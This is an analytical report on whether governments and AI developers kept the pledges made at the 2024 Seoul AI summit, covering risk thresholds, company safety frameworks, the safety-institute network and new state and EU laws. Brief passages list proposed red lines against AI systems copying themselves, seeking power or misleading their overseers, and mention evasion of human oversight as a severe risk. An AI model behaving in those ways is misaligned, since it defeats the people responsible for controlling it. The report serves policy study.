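The programme of the Paris summit included thresholds, but the governments' statement did not. The UK institute and the OECD convened a session there with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several other organisations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post about the session, reports that participants disagreed over whether other industries offer a model. Some argued that frontier AI changes too fast, has too short a record of accidents and has too many uses for anyone to calculate a one-in-a-billion limit. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when its thresholds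 were first discussed.

The post closes with open questions about how to measure risk, how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. It mentions no proposal from any government. According to the post, the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process" of setting thresholds with governments, developers and the public, although the ministers' timetable called for proposals by then.

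The leaked draft of 30 January, the final Paris statement and the OECD's papers do not mention an intergovernmental proposal either. Officials could have exchanged one privately, since W3 did not require publication. But two of the bodies best placed to know ran the session in Paris, and they described a process that was only beginning. Most likely, governments had nothing to put forward. The full survey results, the most substantial product of the OECD's work, came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline. In introducing them, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

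So governments carried out part of the plan. Britain, and some others through the OECD, collaborated with companies, civil society and academia. But the collaboration was meant to identify thresholds, and no public document shows that governments identified any. A lenient reading could still count the pledge as delivered because its main verb is "plan to collaborate", but that reading ignores the purpose of the collaboration.

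The best excuse is scientific, but the scientific problems were already familiar in May 2024, when ministers wrote in the same paragraph as the pledge that the science needed to advance. Many experts in the survey thought that reliable methods for estimating risk did not exist (1.23) and that weak model tests made capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). Ministers also asked only for proposals, which can be provisional. Raman and colleagues argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety for that reason, and several developers had published their own thresholds by the time of the summit. A short paper that compared those thresholds, recommended one and stated its uncertainties would have counted as a proposal.

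### Who let the deadline pass

The Paris and New Delhi texts omit the pledge, and the lists of signatories do not support the possible defence that different governments signed them. The table sorts the 27 pledging countries by the later texts they endorsed, using lists from the Prime Minister of Canada for Paris and the Embassy of India in Belgrade for New Delhi.

| Later texts endorsed | Countries that made the threshold pledge | Number |
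|---|---|---|
| Paris and New Delhi | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | 20 |
| Paris only | Nigeria | 1 |
| New Delhi only | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States | 5 |
| Neither | Türkiye | 1 |

Of the 27 countries that made the Seoul pledge, 21 signed the Paris declaration and 25 signed the New Delhi declaration. The EU endorsed both. All of the 27 except Türkiye signed at least one declaration that omitted the pledge.

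Later endorsers hardly affect the totals. IANS reported Costa Rica and Guatemala among the late additions in New Delhi, but neither had made the Seoul pledge, nor had Colombia. For Paris, CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian list. If the extra one is a country that made the pledge, the Paris total would be 22.

The defence is partly right, since 37 of the 58 countries on the Paris list and 65 of the 90 in New Delhi had not made the pledge. But the 21 on the Paris list that had made it could have issued their own statement there, as ten countries and the EU had done on safety testing at Bletchley, if only to say that they needed more time.

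France and India, which hosted the next two summits, also deserve criticism because both had made the pledge. France agreed in Seoul to a deadline that fell on its own summit, then led the drafting of a statement that did not mention it. India co-chaired that summit and hosted the next. Both governments wanted to discuss other subjects, which explains why the declarations did not mention the pledge, but not why neither government told its partners from Seoul what had become of the proposals.

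The American delay is easier to explain. President Trump rescinded the executive order that contained the American compute threshold on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration had no interest in finishing this piece of its predecessor's work. Britain's case is different because, although it refused to sign the Paris declaration, its institute had organised more of the preparatory work than any other national body. No other government seems to have announced that it was abandoning the pledge or explained the delay.

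China, which never made the pledge, bears no responsibility here, although the British government reported that its officials joined the safety discussions in Seoul.

### Thresholds after the deadline

The thresholds now in use did not come from the Seoul pledge. The nearest thing to a shared one is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act binds five of the countries that made the Seoul pledge (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). This threshold was never shared outside the EU, since the American order had set one ten times higher.

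A compute threshold also serves a different purpose from the threshold in W3. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and Koessler and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For that decision, the EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, completed in 2025. In its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, the drafters asked developers to state when they would stop because their safeguards could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". The code brings thresholds under the supervision of a public authority, which the Seoul pledge never did. But the draft let developers define their own stopping conditions, so two developers could follow it and still tolerate different amounts of risk.

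Other people want governments to start with prohibitions. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a set of red lines. No AI system, they said, should do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
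- carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do these things

Three of the five items on the scientists' list overlap with the Seoul ministers' severe risks. The scientists added cyberattacks and power-seeking, and said AI should not help states, as well as non-state groups, build weapons. Chinese scientists helped draw up the list, but their government did not sign the ministers' narrower statement two months later.

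Red lines are simpler to agree on than risk thresholds, because nobody has to calculate a probability. They also had support in the OECD survey, where experts favoured shutting down a system that crossed one (1.07). Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, told Computer Weekly in 2024 that international agreement on such lines was "vital". Red lines still need testable definitions. The word "substantially" in the line on weapons raises the same difficulty as the ministers' "meaningfully", and vague wording is a bigger problem in a red line, because no safeguard allows a developer to proceed once a model has crossed it.

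In New Delhi in February 2026, governments took up neither red lines nor thresholds. Where no law sets a threshold, each developer still chooses the level at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous, and developers rarely state that level as a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' policies, gives one framework 0% on that criterion. The developer described its critical level as "a qualitatively new threat vector" and mentioned possible deaths in the millions, but did not say how likely such an outcome would have to be for a model to reach that level.

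## Whether the summits reviewed the companies' Seoul commitments

Developers had promised in Seoul to set those levels publicly. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and state in it when a model's risk would become intolerable. This promise is easier to check than most of the governments' own pledges, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

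### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models (outcome 1), be accountable for doing so (outcome 2) and be open about it with outsiders, including governments (outcome 3).

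| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company promised | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training |
| 1 | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and monitor how close a model is to them | The thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
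| 1 | III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | The safeguards |
| 1 | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if safeguards cannot bring the risk back below it | How much risk remains after safeguards |
| 1 | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this | The amount |
| 2 | VI | Adhere to paragraphs I to V and assign roles, responsibilities and resources | The internal arrangements |
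| 3 | VII | Be open about how it carries out paragraphs I to VI | What to withhold because publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| 3 | VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and its adherence to it | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in these paragraphs. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that it involves no outsiders. Under paragraph II, a company's thresholds should also fit relevant international agreements, which would have included any that governments reached under their own pledge on thresholds.

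Paragraph IV contains the strictest promise. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. The eight paragraphs use "commit" as a verb only here, and the promise has no exception for cost or for what competitors are doing.

The introduction gives companies more flexibility by allowing that their approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", because the science is still developing. If their approaches change, companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

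The introduction also contains the duty to publish. Companies undertook to develop their models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework on severe risks. A framework is a plan, so it shows what a company intends to do but very little about what it does. The companies also affirmed eight current best practices, which have no deadline. These include attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and protecting unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

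### Who signed

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four more, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The additions raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three.

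The Paris summit opened three days later, so newcomers that hadn't already published a framework had almost no time to meet the deadline. It is fairer to judge only the original 16 on whether they met it, and all 20 on what they have done since. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, although outside reviewers often rate them alongside the companies that have.

### What the later summits did officially

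No host or participating government seems to have published a list of the companies that met the deadline or a report on what their frameworks contained. There is also no record of a session in Paris or New Delhi where officials reviewed the commitments company by company.

The text of the Seoul commitments made it likely from the start that the summits would not review them. The companies had promised only to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, although the Oxford memo of 2025 says they had promised to present them there. Nobody agreed to collect the documents, and a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty, though others might notice.

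The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official landing page, lists the companies that signed but does not show which of them met their commitments. Its update log has two entries, one for the first publication and one for the companies added in February 2025, three days before the deadline. Officials could have added a column for published frameworks at the same time with little extra work.

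Governments only noted the voluntary commitments in the Paris statement. Officials had done more at the conference near San Francisco and in the Paris session on thresholds, but neither event led to a public account of which companies had complied.

Governments may know more than they have published, since under paragraph VII companies should share sensitive details with their home governments. But if a government checked privately, the public and the other signatories would not have learned from that check whether the promise had been kept.

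The ITU, a UN agency, came closest to giving an official account. In its 2025 governance report, it described the commitments two governments had announced and their February deadline, but it had to rely on figures from a campaign group's tracker for what happened next.

A company-by-company review would have been awkward for France, which would have had to report at its own summit that Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had not published a framework. There is no evidence that this influenced the organisers, and their lack of interest in the Bletchley agenda would be enough to explain why there was no review.

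A year later, the New Delhi Declaration did not mention the companies' commitments. Under the criteria used for the governments' pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments count as cited in Paris and dropped in New Delhi. The companies' commitments had a loose successor in New Delhi, but it covered different subjects.

### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, announced the new commitments on 19 February 2026. Under the first, companies will analyse how people use their AI systems, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the meeting by the consultancy The Asia Group, they will publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form by the next summit. Under the second, they will improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global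 South.

Some accounts give the wrong number of pledges because the minister, Vaishnaw, miscounted. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces "two significant commitments" and then counts to four, but the third and fourth repeat the second in slightly different words. Digital Watch's summary therefore lists four.

Lists of the signatories also differ. The Asia Group names eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of these, omitting Amazon and Cohere. Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage by their first names, so a twelfth company may have taken part, or one company may have sent two people.

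Vaishnaw did not mention Seoul in his announcement. Neither The Asia Group nor Fortune connects the new pledges with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though both mention Seoul as an earlier summit. Seven of the eleven companies had signed in Seoul, and all seven had published safety frameworks, so they could have reported on their earlier promises without having to admit a missed deadline. The other 13 Seoul signatories, including xAI, Mistral AI and all three Chinese companies, are not on The Asia Group's list.

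Fortune's heading for the new pledges, "A pair of safety commitments", is misleading because they do not concern severe risks, thresholds or decisions to stop. On a generous reading, they overlap with two of the best practices from Seoul, where the companies promised to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to report their models' limitations. Usage data or tests in Hindi might contribute to either. But a company could keep both New Delhi pledges without having a safety framework, so they do not reaffirm the central promise of Seoul.

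*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the new pledge on languages "a massive step forward" and the first of its kind. It notes that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests, and that translated tests can miss what matters locally. A health test written in the West and translated into an Indian language may leave out the questions that Indian patients ask about tuberculosis. The paper also calls for companies to publish their results and let independent researchers run tests, and warns that the pledge could otherwise become a "box-checking exercise".

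The usage pledge has a deadline, as the Seoul pledge did. Both New Delhi pledges also have a reporting channel, which the Seoul pledge lacked. The Asia Group expects companies to describe their progress through existing schemes such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Stuart Russell told Fortune it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all.

### Which companies published a framework

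No government tracked whether the companies complied, so the best evidence comes from two non-profits. METR, which tests AI models, lists the published frameworks, and The Midas Project, a technology industry watchdog, grades them.

An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, apparently from soon after the Paris summit, lists eleven frameworks, ten from the original 16 signatories and one from Magic. Seven signatories had published nothing. METR mentions IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), Nvidia had brought the total to twelve.

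| Status of framework | First 16 signatories | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On METR's early list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| Published by December 2025 | none | Nvidia |
| Other documents only | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Nothing counted by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

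Ten of the original 16 companies had published something by around the deadline, and none of the other six had done so ten months later. That is a better record than the governments' on thresholds. But several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the record is not all due to Seoul.

By METR's count, none of the three Chinese signatories had a framework. METR links to a Carnegie article on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones, so Chinese companies may have made similar promises at home. Those promises would not replace the duty to publish a framework, which the three companies accepted when they signed the Seoul commitments.

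METR's list only shows that a document exists, and METR says that including a framework does not endorse its content. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checked whether each of the original 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and graded them. Ten had not, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

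The two counts are consistent. METR found that six of the 16 companies had no framework on severe risks, so if ten fell short on The Midas Project's count, at least four of those must have published a framework with something missing. Meta and xAI are two of these, and xAI's framework was only a draft. Ten companies therefore published a framework, but only six met the commitments by The Midas Project's count.

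Even the six did not receive high marks. The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive the people who run them. The grades are one campaign group's judgement, but anyone can check whether a document or a required part of it is missing.

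### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. The median score was about 18%, partly because the scale is demanding. Even a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score only 54%. But a typical company could triple its score this way, without waiting for better science.

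*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds the frameworks so vague that it is difficult to predict what companies will decide or "determine whether commitments have been kept". The Seoul text ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that publishes a framework with thresholds nobody can test has therefore not done what paragraph II asks.

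Some of the vagueness was deliberate. The framework Meta published for the Paris deadline promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google made a broader reservation in its framework of the same month, calling its protocols recommendations for the whole industry and saying that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. Companies made some of their safeguards conditional from the start, though the Seoul text contains no such conditions.

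The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades developers on their safety practices, drew a similar conclusion five months after the deadline. It found that, with no common legal minimum, a few motivated companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic ones, and the gap was growing. Zhipu AI, a Seoul signatory, failed overall. The report took this as evidence that voluntary pledges are inadequate. The grades show that signing did not bring the companies to a common standard, but they alone do not prove that pledges are inadequate, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without one.

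### Weaker promises to stop in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the companies with the best records were changing their promises too. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. All four had signed the Seoul commitments. The index's reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined frameworks across the industry.

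Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies and research, along with a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Mistral AI and xAI failed, as did DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments.

The index covers only some of the Seoul signatories and many subjects outside the commitments, so its grades do not measure compliance with them. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and Axios notes that its panel includes researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. A less concerned panel might have given better grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

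Mistral AI objected that the index penalises open-source developers. It told Axios that its customers can download its models and build in the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a danger. Its point about concentration of power is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Mistral AI had promised a framework and not published one. The Seoul text has no exemption for models that anyone can download. Paragraph IV is arguably more important for these models, because a developer cannot take back a model that other people have already copied.

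Anthropic's change is the clearest case. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it calls its framework, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Five days before the policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been among the leaders on stage when the New Delhi commitments were announced.

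The new version is built around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which could give outsiders more information about the company's plans and models. If they do, Anthropic has become stronger on paragraph VII, which asks for transparency, although it has become weaker on paragraph IV. Five months after the change, Anthropic still had the highest grade of any company in the index, so the other companies' promises were no better overall.

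### Whether a revised framework breaks the commitment

Companies were always free to revise their frameworks, and some revisions are improvements. Whether a change breaks the Seoul commitments depends on what the company changed and whether it explained why.

| Change | Consistent with the Seoul text? |
|---|---|
| The company moves a threshold because better tests show that the old one was wrong, and says so | Yes |
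| It replaces one safeguard with another that controls the risk as well, and says so | Yes |
| It makes any significant change without publishing its reasons | No |
| It makes its promise to stop depend on what competitors do, and says so | Disputed |
| It deploys a model although it judges that the risks exceed its thresholds | No |

The fourth case is the one that matters for Anthropic, and the companies have a serious argument. In the introduction, the signatories say that their approaches may evolve "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". Paragraph IV is one of the eight, so its promise to stop may evolve too. On this reading, the companies are bound only to the three outcomes, which are very general, and to explaining changes. A company that publishes a new policy with its reasons would then have done everything it promised.

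The case against is that, at the start of the same sentence, companies justify the freedom to change by "the evolving state of the science". A competitor's progress isn't a scientific finding about how to measure or reduce risk. A company could use this clause to raise a threshold it had learned was too cautious. But a company that still considers a risk intolerable and goes ahead because a rival might do so has learned nothing new about the risk.

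The lenient reading also makes the rest of the text almost pointless. If every paragraph can change for any reason, a company could remove its thresholds, its safeguards and its promise to stop, and still comply as long as it announced each change. It is hard to believe that governments understood the commitments this way when they celebrated them in Seoul.

The stricter reading is therefore more convincing. Anthropic's new policy departs from paragraph IV, because the company could now continue in circumstances where it had promised not to proceed "at all". The paragraph's wording gives Anthropic a respectable defence against the charge of breaking its word, which is a good reason to write the next such text more carefully. The same reasoning would apply to the other three companies if they also made their promises depend on competitors. Axios does not report exactly how each one changed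 its policy, so judging them would require comparing their old and new frameworks.

In paragraph IV, companies promised to set out a process and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. A company that publishes a weaker process departs from the first promise immediately, but it breaks the second only if it develops or deploys such a model. A company that revises its framework also stays on the Seoul list, so its original promise stands until it withdraws from it.

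The companies' main reason is competition. In its February 2025 framework, Google argued that some safeguards have much less value to society if only one developer adopts them. Anthropic's new condition about a lead over competitors follows the same logic. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the public is no safer. The argument has some force, particularly for pausing training, because a rival's model could cause the same harm a few months later. It is weaker for deployment, because a company that releases a dangerous model adds to the danger whatever others have released.

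The developers knew they were rivals when they signed in May 2024. A joint promise could help with that, because each company could accept a limit more easily if it could see that the others were keeping to it too. By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had no framework that METR counted. Neither of the two summits after Seoul pointed this out. A company that wanted to justify weakening its own promise could cite the ones that had never carried theirs out. An official list of who had complied would not have forced anyone to pause, but it would have made non-compliance easier to notice and given the other companies some assurance that they were not acting alone.

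## Checking whether work went on after the texts stopped mentioning it

Coders mark a pledge "dropped" when a declaration stops mentioning it, but work on it may have continued. Officials rarely need a line in a declaration to carry on. A laboratory with funding for the year will keep testing models whether or not the summit's host mentions its work.

Textual follow-up, where a later declaration reviews, reaffirms or cites a pledge, is different from practical follow-up, where someone acts to carry the pledge out. Either can happen without the other, so the comparison of texts needs a separate check of what was done.

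### Four things to look for

For each dropped pledge, the check is to look for a responsible body, a budget, a product, and a date after the silence began.

The body doing the work should have a name and staff. A budget shows that somebody expected the work to last, and a list of people working on it is a fair substitute where no sum is public. The work must also have produced something an outsider can read or use, since meetings alone are weak evidence that it continued.

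Strictly, the texts stopped mentioning the nine pledges missing from the New Delhi Declaration on 19 February 2026, the date on that text. But the Paris statement had covered those pledges only with a single general sentence, so a coder could reasonably count from its date, 11 February 2025. One of the cases below passes if counted from the earlier date but does not yet pass from the later one.

A recent update date on a web page is also not evidence that work continued. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) shows an update on 1 June 2026, more than three months after the New Delhi summit, but the report it describes came out in February.

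Finally, work can pass all four tests and owe nothing to the summits. It helps to note whom the people doing it credit.

### The scientific report

The Seoul ministers looked forward to one scientific report and resolved to work together on future ones. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, so publication continued after the Paris summit.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) traces its mandate to the leaders who met at Bletchley Park, but in practice Britain keeps it going. The front matter lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, but gives no budget. The report is Crown copyright, and enquiries go to the British technology department.

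Other governments support the report by nominating members of an advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content, but its membership shows which governments still take part. It includes nominees from 26 of the 27 countries that made the Seoul pledge, all but the United States, and from Brazil, China and Ireland, the three Bletchley signatories missing from the Seoul ministers' text. The European Union, the OECD and the UN also nominated members. So 26 of the 27 countries were still doing something about the pledge just before all or nearly all of them endorsed a declaration that left it out. The absence of an American nominee suggests that the American government was not, although several of the report's senior advisers work at American universities.

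The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword to the report that the New Delhi summit would showcase it, and Bengio did present it there. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also contributed a foreword, which drew attention to model evaluations, "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments, in which a developer promises a safeguard once a model reaches a given capability. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* carried the same statement on 3 February. Sixteen days later, the Indian government's declaration did not mention the report.

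Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he did not expect the summit to produce treaties, but that international coordination "can be informal".

The report clearly continued after Paris, but its second edition came out slightly too early to show whether it continued after New Delhi. That edition does prove that the report was finished when governments left it out of the New Delhi declaration, which rules out the excuse that there was nothing to mention. Only a third edition would show that work continued after that omission.

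On 1 July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel covers seven broad fields, from the economy to human rights. Partly to complement its work, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects the first edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. The UN panel has a different mandate, so its work should not count as delivery of the Seoul pledge. Unlike the Safety Report, however, the panel has a meeting where governments expect to hear from it. It timed its report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in Geneva the following week.

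### The network of institutes

Four of the dropped pledges, numbers 6 to 9, concern safety institutes and what they would do together. The institutes explicitly linked their work to the summit when they founded their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), they wrote that they were "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent.

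The network's ten founding members were the EU and nine countries: Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. All but Kenya had endorsed the leaders' text in Seoul. Germany and Italy had endorsed it too, but they have no institute of their own in the network and take part only through the EU. The network's July 2026 document lists the same ten members. This membership satisfies pledge 7, for a network "among key partners", but hardly satisfies pledge 3, Bletchley's pledge of an "internationally inclusive" network, because Kenya is still the only developing country in it. India, which hosted the fourth summit, is not a member.

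In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI ten months earlier, had described the United States as the network's chair.

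The new name leaves out safety, and the purpose has changed too. The founders wanted a new phase of cooperation on AI safety, while the British announcement is about rigorous measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI. Judging a model's risks requires measuring what it can do, so the change doesn't mean the members stopped caring about danger. But measurement is useful to a company choosing a chatbot as well as to a government worried about weapons, and the later documents are written for both.

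AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out eight points on which the members agreed, including that evaluators should state their objective before they start, publish enough for others to repeat the test, and account for different languages and cultures. It also lists questions they had not settled, including whether evaluations should use risk models, which any shared risk threshold would depend on.

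The second product is guidance on testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July. It is for third-party evaluators, whom governments and businesses hire to test models, and it covers tests marked by computer, often by another language model. Under the guidance, evaluators should define the ability they want to measure, choose existing tests that fit it, and check the automatic marking against human judgement on a sample of answers. They should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but the prompts may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less able than it is.

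This guidance delivers part of pledge 9, in which the Seoul ministers planned to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. But the network excluded propensity evaluations from the guidance, as well as human uplift studies, which measure whether a model helps people do something better than they could without it. Those tests are needed to assess the two severe risks the ministers named, help with weapons and evasion of human oversight. The network says it will address the testing of AI agents next and may cover the excluded tests later.

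By either measure, the guidance came after the texts stopped mentioning the work. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is dated 24 July, five months after New Delhi. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul, held alongside another machine-learning conference, that took place as the guidance was completed. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France had also written papers on three of the open questions from February. The Canadian paper argues for openness about evaluation methods, but for withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The work seems to depend on what each government spends on its own institute, with no visible joint budget.

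The members had also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, confirmed on 13 February that discussions would continue there and said its AI centre would use them to advocate for American interests. A week later, the head of the American delegation told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The American government was willing to work on common testing methods but not to accept global governance, which helps to explain why the work prospered under a technical name.

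By 2026 the summits and the network had stopped crediting each other. The New Delhi signatories did not mention the network, and the introduction to the July guidance gives the network's founding date but does not mention the Seoul statement its founders had affirmed.

### Safety frameworks in law

The third case is the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks, which governments noted in Paris but did not mention in New Delhi. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that a few jurisdictions are turning some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements.

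Three sets of rules now call for a framework. The first is an EU code of practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. The others are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

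| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Large developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where that helps to assess or reduce the risks | The public, with limited redactions | The public |
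| If the developer changes it | It must tell the AI Office | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | It must publish the new version |
| Who enforces it | The AI Office, through the AI Act | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, with higher fines for repeat violations |

The EU code comes closest to the Seoul promise to stop, because signatories undertake to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. It is weaker on publication, since the full document goes to a regulator rather than the public. California's law is stronger on publication and weaker on stopping. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change, but a developer can weaken its promise to pause without breaking that rule if it gives its reasons on time. California's legislators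 in effect adopted the lenient reading of the Seoul commitments and made the explanation compulsory.

None of the three is based on the Seoul text. The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies' commitments were announced. Under the Act, drafters of codes are asked only to take "international approaches" into account, a phrase that would be too general to count as a citation in a declaration. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature said major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but did not say where they had promised to do so. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she presented it as building on California's.

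This is partly fair. Companies had begun publishing frameworks before Seoul, and California's legislators had introduced an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, as Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) recounts. Brookings expected such American developments to influence whether the summits' voluntary commitments became binding. They did, but the summits had no part in making the commitments binding. Seoul's own contribution was to bring in companies from outside the United States and Europe, the companies that the new laws are least certain to reach. One gap may close because Mistral AI, which had still published no framework by METR's count, has signed the EU code. It will have to give the AI Office a framework for any model that the Act treats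 as a systemic risk.

### A pledge cited but not kept

A commitment can also be cited when governments have not publicly delivered on it. The severe-risk thresholds were coded "cited" based only on the Paris statement's sentence about Bletchley and Seoul, although governments had published no proposal by their deadline and have not since.

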